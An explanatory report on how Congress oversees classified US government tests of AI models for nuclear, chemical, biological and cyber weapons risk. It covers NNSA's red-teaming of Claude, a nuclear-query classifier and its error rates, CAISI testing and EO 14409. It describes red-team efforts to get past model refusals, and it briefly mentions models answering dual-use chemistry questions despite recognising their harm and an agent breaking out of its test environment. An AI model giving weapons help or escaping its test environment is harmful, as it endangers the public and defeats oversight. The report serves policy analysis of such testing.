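# Congressional Oversight of Classified AI Evaluations and Restricted Findings on Weapons Risk

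## What classified AI evaluations are and why Congress is told about them

United States agencies test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models to find out whether they could help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. These tests are called classified evaluations when their questions, methods or results are secret under federal classification rules. Congress funds the agencies and writes the laws they work under, and its committees need some account of the results to do either job well. Two general statutes require parts of the executive branch to keep certain committees informed. Congress wrote both before commercial AI models existed, and it is debatable how far they apply to tests of a private company's product.

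### The path of a single finding

The following case is invented. A team at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, where the country's nuclear weapons designers work, receives access to a company's unreleased model and asks it a set of questions about weapons. A specialist reads the answers and judges that one would save a weapons builder real work.

Very few people are allowed to read that answer. It may be Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret from its creation. If so, readers need a clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The testers qualify, as do their managers at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. Most employees of the company that built the model do not. The rules for cyber tests are a little different because Executive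 Order 14409 (EO 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to share their assessments with AI developers, according to the White House text.

The laboratory reports the finding to NNSA and the Secretary of Energy. No general statute specifically lists this kind of event among those that must be reported to Congress within a set time. The committees learn of it if the Secretary decides that it falls under a general duty to inform them, if a specific law requires a report on the subject, or if a member asks a question whose answer would include it.

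The public might learn that the laboratory tested the model, and perhaps see a one-line judgment of the risk. Even this has become less likely since June 2026, when administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its model assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unit continued to test models internally.

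### Evaluations and red-team tests

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which testers give a model a fixed set of tasks, record what it produces and score the output against a standard they chose beforehand. If they give the same tasks to many models under the same conditions, the set serves as a benchmark for comparing them. A raw score on weapons questions means little by itself, since a model may only repeat information found in any university library. Testers therefore also measure what researchers call "uplift", which is how much further a person gets with the model than with a search engine and textbooks.

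In a red-team test, people act as adversaries and try to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. A model with deep technical knowledge and firm refusals may look dangerous on a benchmark that measures knowledge but safe in a red-team test, and the red-team result holds only until somebody finds a way past the refusals. A committee told only that a model is "safe" or "concerning" needs to know which kind of test produced that result.

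Agencies have separate reasons for keeping each part of a test secret. A well-chosen question can reveal which steps in building a weapon are hard, and the scoring guide contains the right answers. An adversary could use the results to choose a model. EO 14409 applies secrecy to the whole procedure. As printed in the Federal Register (2026), it orders agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A lawmaker without access to that process can learn that a model passed the threshold without knowing what the threshold is.

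### Classification, clearances and need-to-know

Most government secrets are national security information, which an official has classified under a presidential executive order. The official picks one of three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) or Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret by statute, without an official having to classify it.

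A clearance is the government's determination, usually after a background investigation, that a person is fit to see information up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the person must also have a need-to-know, which means that whoever controls the information agrees that the person requires it for official work. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on satellites is not entitled to see the results of a test on nuclear questions. Members of Congress and their staff are subject to their own rules, but need-to-know affects them too, because an agency can accept that a committee has a right to a finding and still dispute how many people on the committee should read it.

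### Reports, briefings, notifications and hearings

A report is a document that an agency sends to committees, usually because a law requires it. Committee staff can keep it, compare it with last year's, and check later whether the agency did what it promised.

In a briefing, officials or outside experts speak to members or staff and answer questions, normally behind closed doors and often without a transcript. Companies also give briefings. In April 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on their new models and the implications for cybersecurity, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which relayed a report by Axios. A developer's account of a model's risks may differ from a government tester's. In the same month members watched demonstrations of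 models with their safeguards removed, and Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary". A demonstration can affect lawmakers more than a table of scores usually does, but it leaves the committee with less to check afterwards.

A notification is a short notice that a particular event has happened. Its deadline runs from the event, whereas a periodic report is due on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has happened. A hearing is a formal committee session at which witnesses testify for a record, sometimes under oath. The committee can hold it in public or close it to discuss classified matters.

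Laws that order reports commonly say that the report "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex", which is a separate secret part. This wording makes openness the default but lets the agency decide how much goes into the annex. An agency can comply by submitting a few general unclassified pages and putting everything of substance in the annex. The unclassified part may not be published either, because the agency sends it to the committees and it may go no further unless the law also orders publication. Some bills address this directly. One bill on protecting advanced AI from theft, which ExecutiveGov described, would require two reports to the intelligence committees, each with an unclassified version open to the public.

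### The agencies and their committees

Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who introduced a bill on nuclear testing of AI models in July 2026, told Deseret News (2026) that "people in different parts of the government" were already evaluating risks to highly classified information, such as nuclear information. No single body is responsible for the evaluations or for overseeing them.

NNSA and the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) hold the nuclear expertise. CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, works with developers on a wider range of risks. It is small. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a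 September order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. That order applies to non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so older names remain in the laws that committees work from.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads cyber testing under EO 14409. The order's main scheme is voluntary, and the government asks companies for access to covered frontier models 30 days before release. But there is "no opting-out of the NSA oversight", according to Breaking Defense (2026), and the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models count as covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body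 such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent. The choice also affects Congress, because different committees oversee the two agencies.

| Agency | Part in AI testing | Main House committees | Main Senate committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and the weapons laboratories | Nuclear weapons expertise | Armed Services; Energy and Commerce | Armed Services; Energy and Natural Resources |
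| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Tests of new models with their developers | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| NSA (part of the Defense Department) | Classified cyber benchmark; decision on covered frontier models | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence; Armed Services | Select Committee on Intelligence; Armed Services |
| Defense Department | Military use of AI; formal responsibility for the NSA's task under EO 14409 | Armed Services | Armed Services |
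| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security Department) | Joint work on the EO 14409 process | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

The Appropriations Committees of both chambers fund all five.

Bills do not always go to the committee that knows the agency best. The Armed Services Committees write NNSA's annual authorization, but Maloy's bill, which would direct NNSA to run a new evaluation program, went to the House Science Committee, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which proposed an AI evaluation program at the Energy Department, went to the Commerce Committee. These referrals matter because a law that orders a report also names the committees that will receive it. Members of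 a committee the law does not name may have to ask their colleagues for a copy.

In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The committees that oversee the Commerce Department can question its secretary about CAISI at a budget hearing, but White House offices are harder to question because presidents of both parties have claimed confidentiality for advice from people close to them.

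### The legal basis of oversight

The Constitution does not mention congressional oversight, but the power follows from others that it does grant: Congress makes the laws, and the Treasury may spend only money that Congress has appropriated. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that the power to seek information, and to compel it, is a necessary part of legislating. A committee considering whether to require tests of AI models, or whether to pay for more of them, therefore has a strong legal basis for asking what the existing tests found. But officials have a duty to report findings without being asked only if a statute imposes one.

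Section 501 of the National Security Act of 1947 (50 U.S.C. § 3091) requires the President to ensure that the House and Senate intelligence committees are "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The section does not give the committees a veto. They must promptly alert their own chamber, or another appropriate committee, to intelligence matters that need its attention, so they can pass a finding to Armed Services.

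Section 3091 bars officials from citing the Act as authority to withhold information from the intelligence committees on the ground that telling them would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. The next section of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, places a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and agency heads, but only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency could argue that a weapons finding is one of these "matters" and that it should therefore tell fewer people, or tell them less.

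The phrase "fully and currently informed" has an older use in the Atomic Energy Act. From 1946 to 1977, a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw both civilian and military nuclear work. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *9/11 Commission Recommendations* that the committee used its statutory right to information with arguably unequaled vigor. In 1977, Congress removed the committee's legal basis and wrote a new section 303 that spread this right among several committees. The current section, *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the committees with jurisdiction over their functions fully and currently informed of their activities. The Defense and State Departments have a similar duty on the national security side of nuclear technology. Any other agency must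 provide information about its own work "in the field of nuclear energy" only when a committee with jurisdiction over nuclear energy requests it.

### Whether these duties cover a test of a private company's model

Whether the National Security Act requires agencies to report these tests to the intelligence committees depends on whether the tests are "intelligence activities". The Act never fully defines that term. Section 3091 specifies only that it includes covert actions and financial intelligence activities, which leaves other activities to interpretation. The case for including the NSA's cyber tests is the strongest, because an intelligence agency runs them in secret and the duty on agency heads covers activities that any agency engages in or has others carry out for it. But the NSA also has a defensive mission, and testing an American product that its maker provided voluntarily collects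 nothing about a foreign power. An administration would probably find it awkward to refuse the committees on that argument. The argument for exclusion is much stronger for tests by CAISI or NNSA's weapons scientists, which are not intelligence organizations. The Energy Department has its own intelligence office, however, so the same experiment might fall inside or outside the Act depending on which part of a laboratory conducted it.

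The Atomic Energy Act fits the hypothetical laboratory case better. The Secretary of Energy's duty covers the Secretary's activities in general, including tests that NNSA directs on a private company's product. But the section specifies little about how to fulfill that duty, and it sets no deadline or form. A Secretary who told the Armed Services Committees once a year that the laboratories test AI models, without naming a model or disclosing a result, could claim to have kept them informed. Companies also lend their models voluntarily, so an agency that wants to keep receiving them has a reason to keep its account general.

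The two statutes fit other cases less well. If CAISI ran the same nuclear questions, the Commerce Department would have to answer only on request, and it could dispute whether testing a chatbot is work "in the field of nuclear energy." That clause would not cover a finding about biological weapons. Both statutes also bind officials, not companies, so neither requires a developer that discovers the same weakness in its own laboratory to tell Congress. Members who want a particular finding by a particular date therefore write a reporting provision, which requires a named agency to report to or brief named committees by a set time.

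## How the government tests AI models for weapons-related risk

A reporting provision has to name the agency that holds the finding, and that agency varies by type of weapon. NNSA tests models for nuclear risk, and the NSA tests them for cyber capability. CAISI's work covers chemical and biological weapons and overlaps with the NSA's on cyber. In every case, companies supply their unreleased models voluntarily. The arrangements differ in who writes the questions, where the test runs and who learns the result.

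### NNSA's red-teaming of commercial models

The best-documented tests for nuclear risk are the ones NNSA ran on Anthropic's Claude models. They began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA's experts tested whether someone could misuse the model to help develop a nuclear weapon. The pilot program was scheduled to run through February 2025 and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

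Anthropic supplied the models, and staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) questioned them as an adversary would. A company can hardly do this itself, because few of its employees are cleared to know which facts about weapon design are secret. Without that knowledge, they cannot write realistic questions or tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for working with NNSA, saying that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

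The tests ran on computer systems that the government has approved for top secret information. Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) on such systems. A weapons specialist using a classified system can include a secret fact in a question and see what the model does with it, whereas prompts typed on an ordinary connection go to the company's servers.

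Anthropic's public account of the work contains no sample questions, scores or other results from the red-teaming, and no judgment of how much help Claude could give a weapons builder. It does describe in some detail a tool that the two sides built afterwards.

### The classifier for nuclear queries

After a year of red-teaming, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's team. This is one of the few known cases in which findings from a classified test of an AI model's nuclear risk reached people outside the government in a form they could use.

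Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so the company tested the classifier on artificial prompts. It generated hundreds of these from NNSA's example prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

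The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Anthropic called these results preliminary.

Anthropic did not state the makeup of the test set, but we can calculate it from the three figures. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the overall accuracy is 0.948*p* + (1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.962 gives a *p* of about 0.73, or nearly three-quarters of the prompts. A set of 300 would contain roughly 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 81 benign ones.

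Eighty-one benign conversations are a small sample for a claim of zero false positives. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of benign conversations would still make no errors on a sample that size about one time in twenty. Even a much lower rate matters on real traffic, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If a classifier with a 1 percent false positive rate screened 100,000 benign conversations and 10 dangerous ones, it would flag about 1,000 benign conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

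Anthropic's experience with the deployed classifier partly supports this. When the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic did not say how many such prompts the classifier caught or missed.

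The published figures have other limits. Anthropic refined the classifier using feedback from the same kind of prompts it used to measure it, which tends to make a score look better than later performance. NNSA checked the labels on artificial prompts only, so only Anthropic's own account supports the claim that the classifier works on real users. Anthropic also monitored only an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. Most importantly for a committee concerned with weapons risk, the detection rate measures how well the classifier recognizes a type of conversation, not whether Claude's answers would have helped anyone build a weapon. The red-teaming addressed that question, but its results are not public.

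Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar tools with NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company and the agency had by then been partners for more than a year. Further joint work on the classifier depended on the two staying on good terms.

### The 2026 dispute with Anthropic

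In early 2026, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using it for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump then directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that when NNSA was asked what this meant for its own work, a spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology.

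The reply left open whether a safety test counts as a use. NNSA does not depend on Claude when it red-teams the model, but its testers must run the model on government systems, which a strict reading of the President's direction would prohibit. The classifier is less exposed to the direction because it runs on Anthropic's own traffic. But if cooperation ended, Anthropic would have no one to update the list of indicators or check its labels against classified knowledge.

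In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year on grounds that include "test and evaluation arrangements". The Energy Department could presumably use such an exception to keep testing Claude. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* noted that the NSA was already using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the memorandum allowed for this use.

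An agency head who grants an exception must report it in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a copy for Congress. Relations between Anthropic and the administration appeared to improve later in 2026, when the company was among those that met officials about a voluntary safety accord. The public record still does not show whether NNSA ever stopped testing Claude or whether it tests the model now. A nuclear testing program that leaves out a leading developer could give Congress an incomplete picture of the risk even if every test were sound.

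### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Before NNSA began red-teaming Claude, President Biden had given the Energy Department a general instruction, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models pose nuclear threats. He set out NNSA's role in detail in a National Security Memorandum on AI, later known as NSM-25, which he signed on 24 October 2024. The text the White House (2024) issued divided the testing of frontier models by type of risk. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, would lead unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and be the main point of contact for developers. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and assigned it to the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA. It assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA.

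The instructions to NNSA were the most detailed. NNSA was to seek the ability to run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data. It was also to create and regularly update automated evaluations and build an interface for human red-teamers. It needed a secure way to bring in government models, companies' proprietary models and open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Testers would examine each model largely as its developer had built it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialized material. Fine-tuning matters because an adversary who obtained the model could fine-tune it too.

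The memorandum counted its deadlines from the date of signature:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified testing of models' capacity to aid offensive cyber operations | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Energy Department, through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risk | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear evaluations, within 30 days of NNSA's receiving a model | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
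| AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security Department and AI Safety Institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
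| Energy Department | Send the President a first annual assessment of nuclear and radiological findings | 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| AI Safety Institute | Send the President a first annual report on its safety assessments | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

All of these dates fell after President Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so a new administration with different views on AI policy inherited them.

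The memorandum also gave an agency that tested a model 30 days after completing the evaluation to share the results with the AI Safety Institute, subject to the rules on classified information. If the model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, the Institute would tell the developer. Once a year the Energy Department would send the President a summary of each nuclear evaluation, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a statement on whether the test methods were good enough. The statement on methods would have been especially useful to an outside reader, since a reassuring result from a weak test is little evidence that a model is safe. But the testing provisions did not require the agencies to send any of this to Congress or to publish it.

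NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces NSM-25, along with its associated guidance. The unclassified text of the new memorandum does not mention NNSA or nuclear risk. It gives the Secretary of Energy other tasks, such as working with the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. The memorandum also orders the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing the AI that national security agencies use themselves. It provides for publication only "where appropriate".

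*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare 2026) reads the June memorandum and EO 14409 as signs that the administration had become more cautious about AI after first giving companies a relatively free hand. This fairly describes the policy on cyber risk, but the public text on nuclear risk suggests less caution, because the detailed instruction to test was rescinded and nothing comparable has replaced it. The classified annex that NSPM-11 called for within 90 days might contain a replacement, and NNSA can continue testing under its ordinary authority because the rescission did not ban it. But Congress can no longer cite a public presidential directive requiring an annual nuclear assessment, which is part of the case for the nuclear evaluation program that Representative Maloy's bill would create.

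### The TRAINS taskforce

When tests are divided among agencies, the people who have the model may not be the people who understand the weapon. To bring them together, the AI Safety Institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed its founding members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Homeland Security Department; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

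Its members develop evaluation methods together and run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. The subjects include radiological and nuclear security and chemical, biological and cyber risks. A nuclear specialist from a national laboratory can therefore work on a test for which the Commerce Department holds the agreement with the developer.

The arrangement makes sense scientifically but complicates oversight. One of the ten laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, announced in December 2024 that it had joined the taskforce, whose purpose it described as addressing national security concerns about AI (PNNL, 2024). That laboratory is part of the Energy Department's Office of Science, not NNSA. A reporting provision limited to "evaluations conducted by NNSA" could therefore miss relevant work by another Energy Department laboratory, or a joint test that the Commerce Department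 counted as its own.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI has the widest access to companies' models. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for tests before a model's release, assessment afterwards and joint research.

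Developers frequently give testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers ask for these versions because refusals hide what a model can do, but the results apply to a version that the public never receives. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. Developers learn enough from the tests to make what NIST calls voluntary improvements to their products.

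NIST stated that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The count follows a sentence about testing before release, assessment after deployment and other research, and it appears to cover all of these. Later in the release, NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which describes what the agreements allow. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place in such environments, and the number could be anything from none to most of them. Some secondary accounts have reported that all of the more than 40 evaluations took place in classified settings, but NIST's release does not support that. NIST also did not break the total down by type of risk or by developer.

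Since CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026, outsiders have had to rely on what its partners release. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI under a partnership that began in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, with the best reaching roughly 67 percent. Models often recognized that a question might have a harmful use but answered it anyway.

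These scores measure correct answers, not how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a weapon, so they are only indirect evidence of danger. Still, readers learn the size of the test, who wrote it, how many models took it and how they did, which is far more than anyone outside the government knows about NNSA's tests of AI models for nuclear risk. Scale's benchmark is unclassified, but Scale withheld the questions because a model that has seen them during training can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. An unclassified benchmark can withhold its questions for this reason and still publish overall results.

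### The cyber process under EO 14409

The NSA's cyber testing is the only one of these channels with a current public presidential order behind it. Section 3 of that order, EO 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), sets up the process. The Treasury Department, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Homeland Security Department (acting through its cybersecurity agency) had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to carry it out. They were to consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department (acting through NIST).

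The departments first develop the classified benchmarking process, which assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order does not define those capabilities or specify who writes the test questions. It allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its own model scored.

They next set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director then makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. That phrase could refer to choosing the threshold, finding that a particular model has passed it, or both. In each case, the director's judgment is central, and everyone the director must consult works for the executive branch.

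In the third step, the order calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The order counts back from the release to those partners, which may come before the public launch, although news accounts often describe the access as starting a month before release. For example, if a company planned to give its model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March, the government's access could begin on 30 January, even if the public didn't get the model until well after March.

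The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month may be enough for a first look, since the 2024 memorandum allowed the same time for an initial nuclear evaluation, but it leaves little time for slower work such as a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not.

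Under the framework, the government and the developer also choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses before attackers can use the same model. Elsewhere in the order, the President told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. "Covered" therefore means that a model is powerful, not necessarily that the government wants to keep it off the market.

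Section 3 of the order rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The NSA's director can designate a model without its developer's agreement, but nothing in the order compels a company to hand over a model before release. If a company stayed out of the framework, the NSA would have to test whatever it could get, probably after the model was public.

The order omits two things that matter for congressional oversight. It covers only cyber capability, so a model that could substantially help with a nuclear or biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. It also requires no report to Congress on the threshold or the models that cross it, so the intelligence committees would have to rely on the general duty to keep them informed. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House said the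 framework was ready by the August deadline but would not disclose its contents. The framework remained unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Changes since October 2026

The administration added several measures in the autumn without amending section 3. On 29 September six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories agreed to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to accept outside audits. The law firm did not list nuclear risk. At a later meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance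 by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The audits could produce new evidence about model safety, but private firms would hold it.

On 4 October the President announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report to him and his chief of staff on the risks and opportunities of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relayed reports that the Force's charter covers whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would fill part of the gap left by the general oversight statutes.

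Notification is currently voluntary. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten recommended practices for incidents that occur while a company trains or evaluates AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The recommended steps include notifying the government, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* noted. However, the agencies defined incidents narrowly. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), an agent must have taken significant actions without instruction, and the agencies count actions prompted by an attacker as instructed. This definition would cover a model that broke out of its test environment but not one that gave a tester useful weapons information on request, even though NNSA's red-teamers look for that kind of result.

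## Why findings about nuclear weapons are restricted

When an NNSA red-teamer gets a model to give a useful answer about nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act may make that answer classified before anyone has reviewed it. An equally useful answer about a biological weapon or a cyberattack is classified only if an official decides to classify it. This difference affects who may read a finding, how long it stays classified and how much the model's developer can learn about it.

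### Restricted Data and national security information

Congress defined Restricted Data in 1946 and has changed the definition little since. It covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Under what lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine, the definition applies regardless of who produced the data or how, so it can cover the work of a company or a student as well as that of a weapons laboratory.

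Under the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is Restricted Data until the Director of its Office of Classification makes an initial decision. The Director considers, among other things, whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information. Officials presume that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and that basic science and generic weapons effects are not.

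Officials classify national security information under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. In the U.S. Code, *Control of Information* and *Communication of Restricted Data* contain the main rules for declassifying Restricted Data and punishing its disclosure.

| | Restricted Data | National security information |
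|---|---|---|
| Source of the secrecy | The Atomic Energy Act | An official's decision under an executive order |
| Information from private sources | Covered, though the Energy Department's rules require a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Outside the order unless the government controls it |
| Who can declassify it | The Energy Department, jointly with the Defense Department if the data relate mainly to military use; the President settles disagreements | Usually the official who classified it, or that official's successor or supervisor |
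| Expiry | None | Automatic after a set date, event or period, with exceptions |
| Access | A background investigation, a finding that access will not endanger security, and a need-to-know | A clearance at the right level and a need-to-know |
| Main criminal penalties for disclosure | Up to life in prison for intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation; up to ten years for having "reason to believe" that someone will use the data that way | No single general penalty; prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act, whose most common charge carries up to ten years |

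A committee may also come across "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still classified despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and agencies protect it much as they protect national security information. Another category covers other countries' nuclear programs, so a finding from testing a model on a foreign program could fall into a different category from a finding about American designs.

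These rules apply only to nuclear matters. If a company found on its own that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, classification rules would generally not prevent it from publishing that finding, though other laws, such as export controls, might still apply.

### Restricted Data from a model trained on public text

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, doubts that a commercial model has nuclear secrets to reveal. She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* that a model is only as good as its training data, so Anthropic's nuclear classifier is moot if Claude never had access to such secrets. This is a reasonable challenge to claims about what models can do, but under the law, a model's output can be Restricted Data even if the model has never seen a classified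 document.

One reason is that public text can contain Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so a model that repeats a passage from a website may be repeating a secret. Another is that language models are good at combining facts, and a combination of unclassified facts can be classified. The Department of Energy's classifiers can treat two unclassified facts as Restricted Data if combining them in a particular way produces a classified statement, and can treat a large collection of unclassified items the same way if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

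The rules are less clear when nobody from the government is involved. If NNSA runs a test, the answers are government information and the ordinary process applies. If a company's employee gets the same answer on the company's own servers, without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it as Restricted Data. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but it doesn't have to give any details. A company deciding what to do with its logs needs to know when the answer became secret. The statute's wording suggests that it was secret from the start, while the regulation suggests that it becomes secret when the Secretary signs.

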